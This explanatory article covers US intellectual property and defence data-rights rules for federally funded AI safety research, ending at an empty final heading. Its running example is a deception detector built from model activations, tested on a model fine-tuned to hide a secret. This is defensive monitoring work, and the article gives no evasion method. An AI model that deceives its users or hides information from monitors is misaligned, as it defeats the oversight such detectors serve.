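# Intellectual property and data rights in government-funded AI safety research

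## What safety research produces and how governments pay for it

AI safety research is the study of how to understand, test and control AI systems so that they do what people intend. When a United States federal agency pays for this research, the agreement includes terms on intellectual property (IP), which means inventions, software, writings and confidential information that someone has a legal right to control. These terms determine who owns any resulting inventions, what the government may do with the software and data, and how free the researchers are to release their tools as open source. Most of the rules are older than modern AI. Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, the main statute on federally funded inventions, in 1980, and it has never created a special IP right for AI systems, so lawyers have to fit AI research into existing categories.

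The federal government set out its interest in this research in *America's AI Action Plan*. The White House unveiled the plan on 23 July 2025, and its science policy office led the drafting, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). The plan recommended a technology programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as partners. (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since 2025.) The programme would cover interpretability (making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people), control (making AI systems reliably carry out human intent) and adversarial robustness (keeping them working under deliberate attack). The stated reason, as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* summarises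 it, is that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. DARPA and its partners have since set up such a programme, which offers university researchers access to frontier models, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*.

### An example project

Suppose a university team wants to build a tool that reads the internal activity of a large language model and warns an operator when the model is deceiving its user. A frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable models, lets the team work on one of its commercial models. A federal agency pays the university to do the research, which makes the university the "performer".

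The team feeds the model thousands of prompts, some of which lead it to answer honestly and some of which lead it to deceive. As the model processes each prompt it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and the team's software records them. The team then trains a much smaller program to tell from the activations alone which kind of answer is coming. To check the tool, the team needs a case where it already knows the truth. So it takes a copy of the lab's model, trains it further to keep a particular secret, and sees whether the tool catches it. By the end the project has used or made six things that somebody may want to own, hide or publish:

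- The base weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the lab's model. Whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model. The lab paid for them before the project began, so they are its background IP, the usual term for property that a performer or partner already held.
- The recorded activations, a large store of numbers that the lab's model produced from the university's prompts.
- The code that records and reads the activations, along with the small set of learned numbers inside the tool itself.
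- The fine-tuned model with the planted secret. Its weights are mostly the lab's work and partly the result of the university's extra training.
- A test report on how often the tool was right, and on which weaknesses of the lab's model turned up along the way.
- The method, meaning the general technique for finding the signal, which other people could apply to other models with code of their own.

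*Unbundling AI Openness* argues that weights, training data, architecture and operating records each affect innovation, security and control differently, so asking whether a whole AI system is "open or closed" is too crude. Ownership also needs to be considered separately for each component. The lab and the university could agree on everything about the code and still disagree sharply about the fine-tuned model.

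### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

No single intellectual property right covers a whole AI system. The United States chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, written by lawyers at Sidley Austin, matches each component to the ordinary right that fits it.

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, in exchange for making public how it works. For most inventions the term is 20 years from filing, according to ARPA-H's *Comprehensive Other Transaction (OT) Training* (2026), a course for officials from the federal government's advanced health research agency. The invention has to be new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person, and an abstract idea does not qualify. In the example project, the method is the most likely candidate for a patent, but its eligibility would be in doubt. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the federal appeals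 court that hears patent cases held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible, and a claim to "training a classifier on activations" might look much like that. A specific technique that improves how the model itself runs should have a better chance, particularly since the Patent Office directed its examiners in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) to ask whether a claim improves computer functionality.

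The patent application must also teach a skilled reader how to reproduce the invention. Chambers contrasts two rulings by the Patent Office's appeal board. The board rejected a machine-learning application that disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the system generated its scores, and it upheld one that identified the type of model, the training inputs and outputs, and the training procedure. Applicants don't have to disclose the training data, but a team that patents a method for interpreting a lab's model may have to disclose details of the model that the lab would rather keep secret.

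Copyright protects original expression recorded in a lasting form, even if it is unpublished and carries no notice. The owner controls copying, adaptation and distribution. Copyright covers the team's source code and the prose of the test report, but not the algorithm behind the code or the measurements in the report, because it does not protect ideas, methods or facts. A rival who reads the report may therefore write new code for the same method.

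US courts have held that a copyright requires a human author and a patent requires a human inventor, so code written entirely by an AI agent has no copyright owner. That could matter a great deal to a research team that leaves most of its programming to AI agents.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out, and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The holder does not register or publish it. Protection can last indefinitely and covers material that patent and copyright may miss, including bare numbers, abstract methods and knowledge of what failed. It does not protect against a competitor who independently discovers or reverse-engineers the same information.

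Public disclosure ends a trade secret because secrecy is part of the definition, and taking the file down afterwards does not normally restore the right. Registering copyright in software can also disclose a secret. The registrant sends a deposit copy to the Copyright Office, where members of the public may ask to see it, and Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* warns that any public part of the deposit loses its trade secret status. A lab can show its weights to a university under a confidentiality agreement and keep the secret, provided that the agreement and the security behind it are serious. A government agency can receive secrets on similar terms, so the exact wording of its permission to pass material on is important.

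### Copyright in weights

Some of the law on weights is reasonably firm. Copyright requires a human author, and the United States has no separate database right like the European Union's. The lawyers in Chambers conclude from the human-author rule that weights are unlikely to attract copyright, since a training process rather than a person generates the numbers. They also think weights on their own are unlikely to be patentable. But this is a prediction, because as of mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights. A lab might still argue that its engineers' choices of data and training settings amount to authorship.

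The same guide treats embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces from content, as unprotected. An original selection of them may have a thin copyright that does not cover the individual numbers. The same reasoning should apply to activations, which are similar. In practice, the lab therefore relies on secrecy and contracts to protect the base weights, the fine-tuned model and the activations. A lab that publishes weights under a licence may have no copyright to license, and the weights are no longer secret.

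A separate dispute concerns copyright in the works used to train models. Models learn from books, articles and code, and some can reproduce passages from them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) says it is unclear whether the weights therefore count as a "copy" of those works under the Copyright Act. At a minimum, the work would have to be fixed in a material object, and the paper ties this to whether someone can reliably perceive or reproduce the work from the weights. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) describes two positions. The scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model contains a copy of whatever it has memorised, and a German court took this view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Another scholar, Bracha, replies that this view focuses on the physical side of copying rather than the expression that copyright protects. The paper adds that attacks that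 reconstruct training data from a model do not necessarily prove that the model contains a copy of that data.

If American courts agreed with the German court, a team that published its fine-tuned model might also be distributing books whose copyrights belong to third parties. No agreement between the lab, the university and the agency could make that legal, but fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying, might.

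### Four forms of federal funding

Federal law sorts most agreements by their main purpose. The tests are in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2023).

An agency uses a procurement contract when the principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, or when it decides in a particular case that a procurement contract is appropriate. DARPA would ordinarily use one if it wanted the deception detector for military operators.

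Under a grant, an agency transfers money or something else of value to support a public purpose that a federal law authorises, and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. NSF would be making a grant if it paid the university to advance the science of interpretability and then waited for the results.

A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects substantial involvement in the work. For instance, CAISI staff might design the test cases with the university team.

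An other transaction is a binding agreement, typically for research or prototypes, that is not a procurement contract, grant, or cooperative agreement. The parties can negotiate its IP terms. An agency needs authority from Congress to use one. NASA has had a form of this authority since 1958, according to ARPA-H. Within the Defense Department, Congress first gave it to DARPA, for research projects, in 1989, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). NSF also has such authority, as does the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISI sits, so every agency that the AI Action Plan named for its safety programme can use other transactions.

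Not counting pure research, the Defense Department committed more than $18 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2024, about ten times the $1.8 billion it had committed eight years earlier. Part of the appeal is that both sides can start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Companies that do not usually work for the department had told GAO that concerns about intellectual property were one reason they stayed away. GAO also warns that the same freedom can reduce accountability and transparency.

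The type of funding agreement determines which standard IP rules apply before negotiations begin. The table follows ARPA-H's summary for its officials. The Federal Acquisition Regulation sets the government's general rules for purchasing, and 2 CFR Part 200 is the equivalent for grants.

| Form | Bayh-Dole Act (inventions) | Acquisition Regulation | 2 CFR Part 200 | Are IP terms negotiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
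| Procurement contract | Yes | Yes | No | Somewhat |
| Grant | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Cooperative agreement | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Other transaction | No | No | No | Yes |

When more than one programme or appropriation funds a project, the U.S. Code lets an agency use different kinds of agreement for different parts of the work. The university could hold a grant for the method while the lab signed an other transaction agreement for the part that involves its model weights.

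### Owning and licensing

Even when the federal government pays for research, the creator generally owns the IP throughout the deal, according to the Defense Department's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). The government receives a licence, which is permission to use the material on stated conditions. This holds even when the government takes unlimited rights, the broadest defence licence category. In rare cases, the creator formally transfers ownership.

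So the university in the example could give an agency a very broad licence to its code and still own the code, sell it, or release it as open source, unless another term of the agreement prevented this. The lab could also keep ownership of its weights, but they could lose most of their value if the licence allowed the government to give copies to anyone.

According to the guidebook, "data rights", the usual name for the government's licence, cover copyright and trade secrets in technical data and software, but not patents. The detector's code and test report therefore come under one set of terms and the method, if anyone patents it, under another. A licence is also of little use to an agency that never receives the material. The Defense Department tells its buyers to match the rights they negotiate with deliverables, the items that the agreement obliges the performer to hand over. A lab that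 worries about its weights therefore has to negotiate both how far the government's licence extends and whether the weights are on the list of deliverables.

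## Who owns inventions under the Bayh-Dole Act

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, an organisation that receives federal research money may keep the patents on what it invents if it reports each invention and meets a series of deadlines. The government gets a free licence to use the invention and some power over how the owner exploits it. In the deception-detector project, the Act governs only the method for finding the signal. The Act does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements.

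### Which inventions count

The Act applies to "subject inventions". eCFR's *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms*, the government's online text of the regulation, defines these as inventions that the performer conceived or "first actually reduced to practice" while doing work under a funding agreement. An inventor conceives an invention by forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Someone actually reduces it to practice by building it or carrying it out and showing that it works for its purpose. In ordinary patent law, filing a patent application can count as reduction to practice without a working test, but the word "actually" rules that out here.

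An invention is a subject invention if it is either conceived or first made to work under the grant. As the law firm Foley & Lardner points out, this includes an invention that was conceived before the grant and first made to work under it. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab worked out in 2025 how to detect deception from a model's activations, wrote the idea down and never tested it. If the lab then joins a university's grant-funded project as a subcontractor and runs the first successful test there, the method becomes a subject invention, even though the idea came entirely from private work and even if the lab had already applied for a patent. The lab can avoid this by running a successful test at its own expense beforehand and keeping dated records of it.

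A lab that takes on part of the funded research has the same duties as the university, because the regulation's definition of a funding agreement includes research subcontracts of any type. A lab that only lets the university use its model is probably not a party to any funding agreement, so the Act should not cover its own inventions. If one of that lab's engineers invents something jointly with a university researcher, at least the university's share would be a subject invention.

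An invention remains subject to the Act when private money supports the same project, even if the performer keeps separate accounts. A separate private project is exempt if it falls outside the planned and committed activities of the government project and does not diminish or distract from them. The regulation's example is a government project to expand scientific understanding alongside an industry project that turns that knowledge into usable technology. A university could therefore study how deception appears in activations under a federal grant and build a commercial monitor under a separate contract with a lab. It could also use equipment from the first project in the second, as long as this did not interfere with the government work or add to its cost.

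An agency can restrict or remove the performer's right to keep title (ownership) in a few situations, including "exceptional circumstances" and some intelligence work. It has to justify the decision in writing, and the performer has 30 working days to appeal. When the agency's reason is national security, the performer regains the right to choose ownership if the agency does not classify the invention within six months of the report. (The Energy Department has somewhat different rules.)

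### *Stanford v. Roche* and employee agreements

The Act lets a performer "retain" title, which implies that the performer already has it. Under American patent law, an invention first belongs to the person who made it, and an employer normally acquires it through a written assignment. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether federal funding changes this.

Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, agreed in writing to assign his inventions to the university. He then went to the company Cetus to learn a technique for copying DNA, and signed a visitor's agreement there with the words "do hereby assign". Holodniy devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, which Stanford tested and patented, partly with federal money. Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus's business and sold test kits, and Stanford sued Roche for infringement.

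The federal appeals court held that Holodniy had only promised in Stanford's form to transfer his rights in the future, whereas the Cetus form transferred them as soon as the invention existed. Roche therefore owned his share. Stanford argued that the Bayh-Dole Act had given it the invention anyway, but the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Act does not automatically move title from an inventor to the inventor's employer.

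A doctoral student might spend a summer at a frontier lab because the lab will not let its model weights leave the building. That student could easily repeat Holodniy's mistake. If the lab's visitor form transfers inventions immediately, and the student has only promised to transfer them to the university, the lab could end up owning the student's share of the method. The government might also lose its rights to that share under the Act, because the Court read the Act as covering only inventions that belong to the performer.

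Performers must now have written agreements that require their federally funded researchers to disclose and assign inventions, as Stites & Harbison's *Potential Changes to Enforcement under the Bayh-Dole Act* explains. A promise to assign may meet this requirement but still fail to give the performer ownership, as Stanford's did. The safer wording is "hereby assign", in an agreement that everyone on the project, including students who are not employees, signs before the work begins.

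### A timeline for one method

The statute requires a performer to disclose an invention within a "reasonable time" (Federal Register, 2018). The Commerce Department has delegated the detailed rules to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table applies the regulation's deadlines, as Foley & Lardner list them, to a university team that publishes its interpretability method soon after finding it.

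| Date | Step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | The researchers describe the method in writing to the university's patent staff | This starts a two-month period for telling the agency |
| 3 May 2027 | The university reports the method through iEdison, NIST's online system | This is the last day of the two months, and it starts a two-year period for choosing whether to keep title |
| 2 June 2027 | The team posts its paper | US law now gives the university one year to apply for a patent |
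| 1 October 2027 | The university elects to keep title | It had until 3 May 2029, but because of the paper the agency could have moved this up to as early as 3 April 2028 |
| 16 March 2028 | The university files a provisional application, a simpler filing that secures an early date | It had to file by 2 June 2028; without the paper it would have had until 1 October 2028 |
| 16 January 2029 | The university files the full application | The limit is ten months after the provisional, not the usual twelve |

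The patent application must state that the government supported the work and has certain rights in the invention. The university also signs a document confirming the government's licence, reports on the invention's use if the agency asks, and gives at least 60 days' notice before it abandons a patent or application. Agencies may extend the disclosure, election and filing deadlines. The latest amendments, from March 2023, cover only agreements signed after they took effect, unless the agency adds them when it amends an older agreement (Federal Register, 2023), so a team on an old grant would need to check its own clause to see which version applies.

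Publishing a paper is the step most likely to cause trouble for safety researchers, since they often post results within days of finishing. Many countries outside the United States have no general one-year grace period, so a team that publishes before filing may immediately lose the ability to get patents there.

If the university misses the deadline for disclosure or election, the agency can demand title. The agency once had to do so within 60 days of learning about the lapse, but NIST removed that limit in 2018, so a university can now lose its patent years after the mistake. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), the Federal Circuit let the Army take title to a gas-mask invention from a contractor that had described parts of it in progress reports but had never filed the required disclosure form. A research team's monthly updates to its DARPA programme manager may therefore not count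 as disclosure.

A university that does not want a patent can report the method and decline title. The agency may then claim title. If neither the agency nor the inventors apply for a patent in time, anyone may use the published method.

### The government's licence and the manufacturing rule

When the performer keeps title, the government receives a nonexclusive, irrevocable, paid-up (royalty-free) licence to use the invention anywhere in the world. The government may also have others use the invention on its behalf. If the university patented the deception-detection method and licensed it to one lab, the Defense Department could still hire a rival lab to use the method to build a detector for military systems, and the university could not stop it.

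Foley & Lardner say that the government has no reason to use this licence for many technologies, but that the licence can reduce a patent's value when the government is the main customer. This is a reasonable concern for a company that hopes to sell monitoring tools to the military. But the licence does not give the government or the rival any code, activations or weights, so the rival would have to build its own detector from the public description in the patent.

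The US manufacturing preference applies only when an owner grants someone the exclusive right to use or sell a subject invention in the United States. That licensee must agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States, unless the agency waives the requirement. Individual agreements can contain stricter terms. It is unclear what "manufacturing" monitoring software would involve, though a chip with the method built into it would be an easier case.

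When they license an invention, universities and other nonprofits must also give preference to small businesses that can bring it to market. They must share royalties with the inventors and spend the rest on research or education. They generally need the agency's approval to transfer ownership of a US patent, so a frontier lab that wants to own what its university partner invents generally needs that approval as well as a contract with the university.

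### How the rules reach large companies

Congress wrote the Act for universities, other nonprofits and small businesses. President Reagan extended the policy to large companies in a 1983 memorandum. In 1987 he issued Executive Order 12591, which directed agencies to let contractors of any size keep title in exchange for royalty-free government use. The regulation now refers to that order and covers businesses "regardless of size". NASA and the Energy Department are partial exceptions, because older statutes give the government title to some inventions by large companies unless the agency waives it.

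A large frontier lab would therefore usually keep its patents under a federal research contract, but mainly because of presidential policy, which a later president could change more easily than Congress could change the Act. March-in rights, by contrast, apply to large companies under the Act itself.

The Defense Department has a separate patent clause for large businesses, numbered 252.227-7038. The 2012 version gave a company eight months after disclosure to elect title, compared with two years under the standard clause. The department revised its acquisition rules on 1 February 2026, so a lab should check the deadline in its own contract.

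### March-in rights and the Harvard case

March-in rights allow the funding agency to require the owner or exclusive licensee of a subject invention to license it to someone else on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists the four grounds in the statute:

- The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
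- Action is necessary to meet a health or safety need that the owner or licensee is not reasonably satisfying.
- The owner or licensee is not meeting a federal regulation's requirements for public use.
- An exclusive licensee has broken the US manufacturing agreement, or the owner never obtained one or a waiver.

If a company held exclusive rights to the only reliable method for detecting deception and refused to license it, an agency might invoke the second ground, arguing that other developers needed the method to protect the public. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this argument. GAO found in February 2026 that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights, so courts have had no chance to interpret the grounds. Agencies had declined all of the roughly one dozen requests they had received, most of them about the prices of drugs and other medical technologies.

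The best-known requests concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. The Department of Health and Human Services rejected them in 2023, partly because the drug was already widely available and the proceedings would be long relative to the remaining life of the patents. Delay would be a greater problem in AI, where a method could be obsolete before the appeals ended.

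In December 2023, NIST proposed guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price. About 91% of the 51,762 comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it, mostly arguing that companies would be less willing to license university inventions. NIST told GAO that the agencies had not reached consensus and that, as of December 2025, it had no timeline for finishing the guidance.

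The Commerce Department has meanwhile threatened to use the power for the first time. On 8 August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard that the department was starting to act against the university's federally funded patents. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains that he threatened both to license Harvard's patents to third parties through march-in rights and to take title to inventions that Harvard had failed to disclose or elect on time. Lutnick also accused the university of neglecting the preference for US industry and failing to put inventions to practical use.

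The march-in threat appears procedurally weak. An agency must first notify the owner in writing that it is considering a proceeding and try to resolve the matter informally. Its formal notice must then state the facts behind the action and the proposed licence's field of use. According to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, Lutnick did not follow this procedure. Stanford law professor Lisa Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that the department had set out no legal theory and that the motive seemed political. Harvard has disputed the allegations. The threat to take title may be more serious for any patents with a reporting failure, because the agency would not have to prove a health need or a lack of commercial effort.

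In February 2026, six months after the letter, GAO reported that no agency had yet exercised march-in rights. The department had therefore not used them against Harvard, although that does not settle its review of the university's compliance. Other universities can protect themselves from the threat of losing title to inventions by keeping accurate records and disclosing inventions promptly.

### Proposals for a share of patent income

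Lutnick has also argued that the government should receive half of the profit from university patents. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he wanted to begin with a few universities and then reach a "master deal". On 24 September 2025, NIST issued a broad funding solicitation under which it might require recipients to pay royalties or otherwise share revenue with the Commerce Department (Physics Today, 2025). This matters to safety researchers because CAISI is part of NIST.

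The idea targets licensing income and would leave ownership with the university, as lawyers writing for Mondaq note in a partial defence of it. Opponents say it would raise little money and discourage licensing. IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick’s Royalty Grab* (2026) puts the revenue at no more than $1.8 billion a year, and estimates that economic activity from academic patents already produces over $6 billion a year in federal taxes. That article is advocacy, but the comparison suggests that even a small drop in licensing could cancel much of the gain. Zhang also cites critics of the Act itself, who think it pushes universities towards exclusive licences and keeps basic knowledge away from other scientists.

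In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) attacks a recent suggestion that the government manage its research spending like a venture fund. On 29 May 2026, the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed a rewrite of the general grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal would leave the Bayh-Dole Act untouched, according to *OMB grant reforms put commercialization pipeline at risk, stakeholders warn* (Ritti, 2026). As of the August 2026 update to the government's online text, the Bayh-Dole regulation's definitions of subject inventions and its list of exceptions had not changed since March 2023.

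### How much this matters for safety research

Patents will have limited importance for much safety research. Researchers usually want others to adopt their methods, so they publish them, and many never apply for a patent. If no application is filed within the one-year grace period after publication, the published method can no longer be patented. The government then needs no licence to use it, and there is no patent on which an agency could exercise march-in rights. The university must still report any invention that may be patentable, but the burden is mostly paperwork.

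The regulation covers any invention that "is or may be" patentable, so doubts about whether machine-learning methods are eligible for patents don't excuse a team from disclosing them. Computer technology appears in about one in ten patents that disclose federal support and have application dates from 2000 to 2024 (13,720 of 129,643, by GAO's count).

A university that releases its detector as open source also needs to coordinate with its patent office, because some open-source licences give users a patent licence. That would be hard to reconcile with an exclusive patent deal with one company.

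A frontier lab has more reason to worry, mainly about ideas it had before the project. It may have hundreds of untested ideas in internal documents, and its employees may not remember which ones have since been shown to work. If the first successful test of an idea happens in a funded project, the government gets a permanent licence to a method that the lab regards as its own. The lab can limit this risk by listing its existing inventions in the agreement, testing its important ideas before the project starts, and defining the funded work narrowly. A patent licence under the Act does not oblige the lab to hand over its model weights.

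### When an AI system conceives the invention

Researchers increasingly ask AI agents to propose methods as well as write code. That makes it harder to apply the rule that only humans can be inventors, which the Federal Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). In November 2025 the Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions, which had used the test for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed enough alongside the AI system. Examiners now treat AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software, and apply the ordinary test of conception to the people involved.

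Suppose a researcher decides to compare activations from two particular layers of a model, works out how to combine them into a warning signal, and has an agent write and run the code. The researcher conceived the method and the agent helped reduce it to practice, so the university can apply for a patent and the Act applies as usual. Now suppose the researcher only asks an agent to find a better deception detector, and the agent produces a complete method that no person had thought of. Stating a goal and recognising a good result is probably not conception. If it isn't, the method has no human inventor and can't be validly patented.

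The Act does not directly address inventions conceived only by an AI system. It defines an invention as something the law can protect, so such a method is probably not a subject invention. The university would then have no duty to disclose it, and the government would have neither a licence nor march-in rights. Because nobody could patent the method, the government could still use it freely after learning how it worked. But a lab could keep the method secret, and the agency would then have to rely on the deliverables and data rights in its agreement.

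It will often be hard to tell who conceived what, especially after a researcher has worked with several agents for weeks. Performers should report doubtful cases, because reporting an unpatentable method wastes some effort, but wrongly crediting an AI system and not reporting can lose them title to a valuable invention. They should also keep the prompts, outputs and notes that show what each person contributed.

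## Defence data rights over technical data and software

When the Defense Department pays for research through a procurement contract, its rules on data rights determine what it may do with the software and technical information. The government receives one of four standard licences, depending mainly on who paid for the development. (Grants and other transactions have their own terms.)

### The change in February 2026

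These rules are part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department of War's additions to the government's general purchasing rules. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers, who award and manage contracts, have had to use a replacement text, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. A class deviation is an order to depart from a published regulation across a class of contracts. The department issued this one on 21 January 2026 and had not revised it by April, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*.

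The deviation stays in force until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations. The department plans to finish the overhaul through formal rulemaking with public comment, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), so the wording could change again. Until then, the codified regulation may still contain the old clauses. Contracts signed before February 2026 normally keep their original clauses.

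Much of the deviation's substance predates it. *Better Buying Power*, a 2014 Department of Defense summary, includes the same four licences and the same funding test. The most visible change is that one clause, 252.227-7989, now covers both technical data and software, which used to have separate clauses.

| Subject | Old clause | Clause since 1 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in non-commercial technical data | 252.227-7013 | 252.227-7989 |
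| Rights in non-commercial software | 252.227-7014 | 252.227-7989 |
| Technical data about commercial products | 252.227-7015 | 252.227-7990 |
| List of asserted restrictions | 252.227-7017 | 252.227-7992 |
| Small-business research awards | 252.227-7018 | 252.227-7993 |
| Handling other companies' restricted material | 252.227-7025 | 252.227-7994 |
| Deferred ordering | 252.227-7027 | 252.227-7995 |
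| Deferred delivery | 252.227-7026 | None |
| Withholding payment for late or faulty technical data | 252.227-7030 | 252.227-7996 |
| Challenges to restrictions | 252.227-7019 and 252.227-7037 | 252.227-7997 |

### Software and technical data

The rules define software to include programs, source code, and the design details, algorithms and formulae that would let someone recreate the program. Software does not include computer databases, which are collections of data that a computer can process. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information. It includes software documentation, such as user manuals and installation instructions, but not the software itself.

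In the example project, the detector's code is software and the test report is technical data. Model weights and activations are harder to classify, and the next section covers them. The classification matters because the narrowest licence for software differs from the narrowest one for technical data, and some exceptions apply only to software or only to technical data.

### The four standard licences

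Unlimited rights let the government use, change, copy and release the material in any way and for any purpose, and authorize others to do the same. The Defense Department could post the detector's code on a public website or give it to a competitor, and the performer could not stop the competitor from selling a commercial product that contains it.

Government purpose rights let the government use the material freely within government and share it with outsiders for government purposes only. A government purpose is any activity to which the US government is a party, including competitive procurement and sales to foreign governments. The department could give the code to a rival company and ask it to build the next version for the military, but the rival could not put the code into a commercial product. The rival must first sign a standard nondisclosure agreement or hold a government contract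 with an equivalent clause. Only the performer may use or license the material commercially during this period.

The period lasts five years by default, and then the government's rights become unlimited. It begins when the parties sign the contract, modification or option that required the development, not when the performer delivers the result. A team that takes four years to finish its software has about one year of commercial exclusivity left. Either side may ask to negotiate a different period, so a performer with a slow project should ask for a longer one.

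Limited rights apply only to technical data. The government may use, copy and change the data internally, but may not manufacture anything from it or release it to outsiders without the owner's written permission. There are three exceptions: emergency repairs, disclosure to support contractors that help the government manage the programme, and disclosure to a foreign government that needs the data for evaluation or information. The foreign government may not receive detailed manufacturing or process data. Under any of these exceptions, the government must notify the owner, and the recipient may not pass the data on.

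Restricted rights apply only to non-commercial software. They let the government run the program on one computer at a time, make backup copies and modify it. The government may transfer the program to another agency if it destroys its own copies and notifies the owner. It may also let contractors work on the software for certain purposes, such as correcting defects, combining it with other programs or responding to an urgent tactical situation. Those contractors may not reverse-engineer the software for any other purpose. An agency that wants to run the program on a cluster of machines needs broader terms in its contract.

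Even the two narrowest licences let some outsiders see a company's material, including valuable secrets, though the rules offer some protection. A support contractor may not be affiliated with a direct competitor of the main contractor or its first-tier subcontractors on the programme, and the material's owner can require the support contractor to sign a nondisclosure agreement with it directly. But if an outside recipient misuses properly marked material, the performer agrees to seek compensation only from that recipient, not from the government.

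### Who paid for the development

The licence for software generally depends on who paid to develop it. For technical data about an item, component or process, the licence depends on who paid to develop the thing the data describes. If a company designs a device with its own money and the department later pays for a document describing the design, that payment alone does not make the document government-funded data. When a contract calls only for a conceptual study or similar work and nobody develops an item, the licence depends on who paid to create the data.

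The Department of War sets three outcomes:

- If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights.
- If the government and a private party both paid, it gets government purpose rights.
- If private money paid for all of it, the government gets limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software.

Mixed funding has no minimum share, so a performer that pays 5% of a component's cost falls into the same category as one that pays 95%. This gives performers a reason to put some of their own money into a component they hope to sell, and to avoid charging the government for even small amounts of work on software they have already built.

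A program counts as developed once someone has run it and tested it enough to show skilled people that it can reasonably be expected to work as intended, even if it isn't ready for sale. As with inventions under the Bayh-Dole Act, a lab should therefore test its own tools before the contract begins and keep dated records.

"Private expense" includes indirect costs and any cost that the performer does not allocate to a government contract. Indirect costs are overheads, such as a company's general research budget, that the company spreads across all of its work. They count as private even though the government reimburses part of them when it pays the company's contracts. Only costs charged directly to a government contract count as government money.

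The definition of private expense does not mention grants. Suppose a university built a software library with an NSF grant and now wants to use it in a Defense Department contract. Under a literal reading, the library would count as developed at private expense because its cost was never allocated to a government contract. A contracting officer might well resist that reading, and the government may already hold rights in the library under the grant, so the university should settle the question before it signs the contract.

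If work under a fixed-price contract costs more than the fixed price, the performer's extra spending does not turn a government-funded component into one with mixed funding. Otherwise a performer could narrow the government's rights by exceeding its budget.

Officials should apply the test at the lowest practicable level, which for software is the smallest part they can practicably separate, such as a sub-routine that performs a specific function. One product can therefore contain parts under several licences.

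### A worked example

Suppose that a company signs a contract with the Defense Department on 1 March 2027 to build a deception monitor for non-commercial use. The monitor has three parts:

- A library that records a model's activations. The company built and tested it before the contract, at a cost of $400,000.
- A module that classifies the activations. The company charges its full cost of $600,000 directly to the contract.
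- An alert system that warns the operator. It costs $200,000, of which the company charges $150,000 to the contract and pays $50,000 from its general research budget.

| Component | Government money | Private money | Government's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording library | $0 | $400,000 | Restricted rights, with no end date |
| Classification module | $600,000 | $0 | Unlimited rights from the start |
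| Alert system | $150,000 | $50,000 | Government purpose rights until 1 March 2032, then unlimited rights |

The government paid $750,000 of the $1.2 million total cost. Officials should assess the funding of each part of the monitor separately, so the company can keep the library under restricted rights indefinitely. If they treated the monitor as a single product, all of it would count as mixed-funded, and the government would gain unlimited rights in the library in March 2032. The company should keep the library in its own code repository, with its own cost records and tests, to make the separation easy to prove.

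In 2029 the department wants a rival company to take over maintenance. It can give the rival the module with no conditions and the alert system for government work only. The rival may correct defects in the library as part of a service contract but can't use the library in its own products. If the rival is to build a new monitor that runs on many machines at once, the department will have to buy a broader licence to the library or pay someone to write a replacement.

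If the company had charged the library's $400,000 cost to overhead, and the government had reimbursed 30% of that overhead through other contracts, the library would still count as privately funded, even though taxpayers would have paid $120,000 of the cost. If the module had a fixed price of $600,000 and cost $700,000 to build, the government would still have unlimited rights, because the company's extra $100,000 would not count as private funding.

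The company should be more careful about improving the library during the project. If it charges $20,000 of improvements to the contract and writes them as a separate sub-routine, the government gets unlimited rights in that sub-routine alone. If the engineers instead spread the changes throughout the library, the department could argue that the new version has mixed funding.

### Exceptions that ignore the funding

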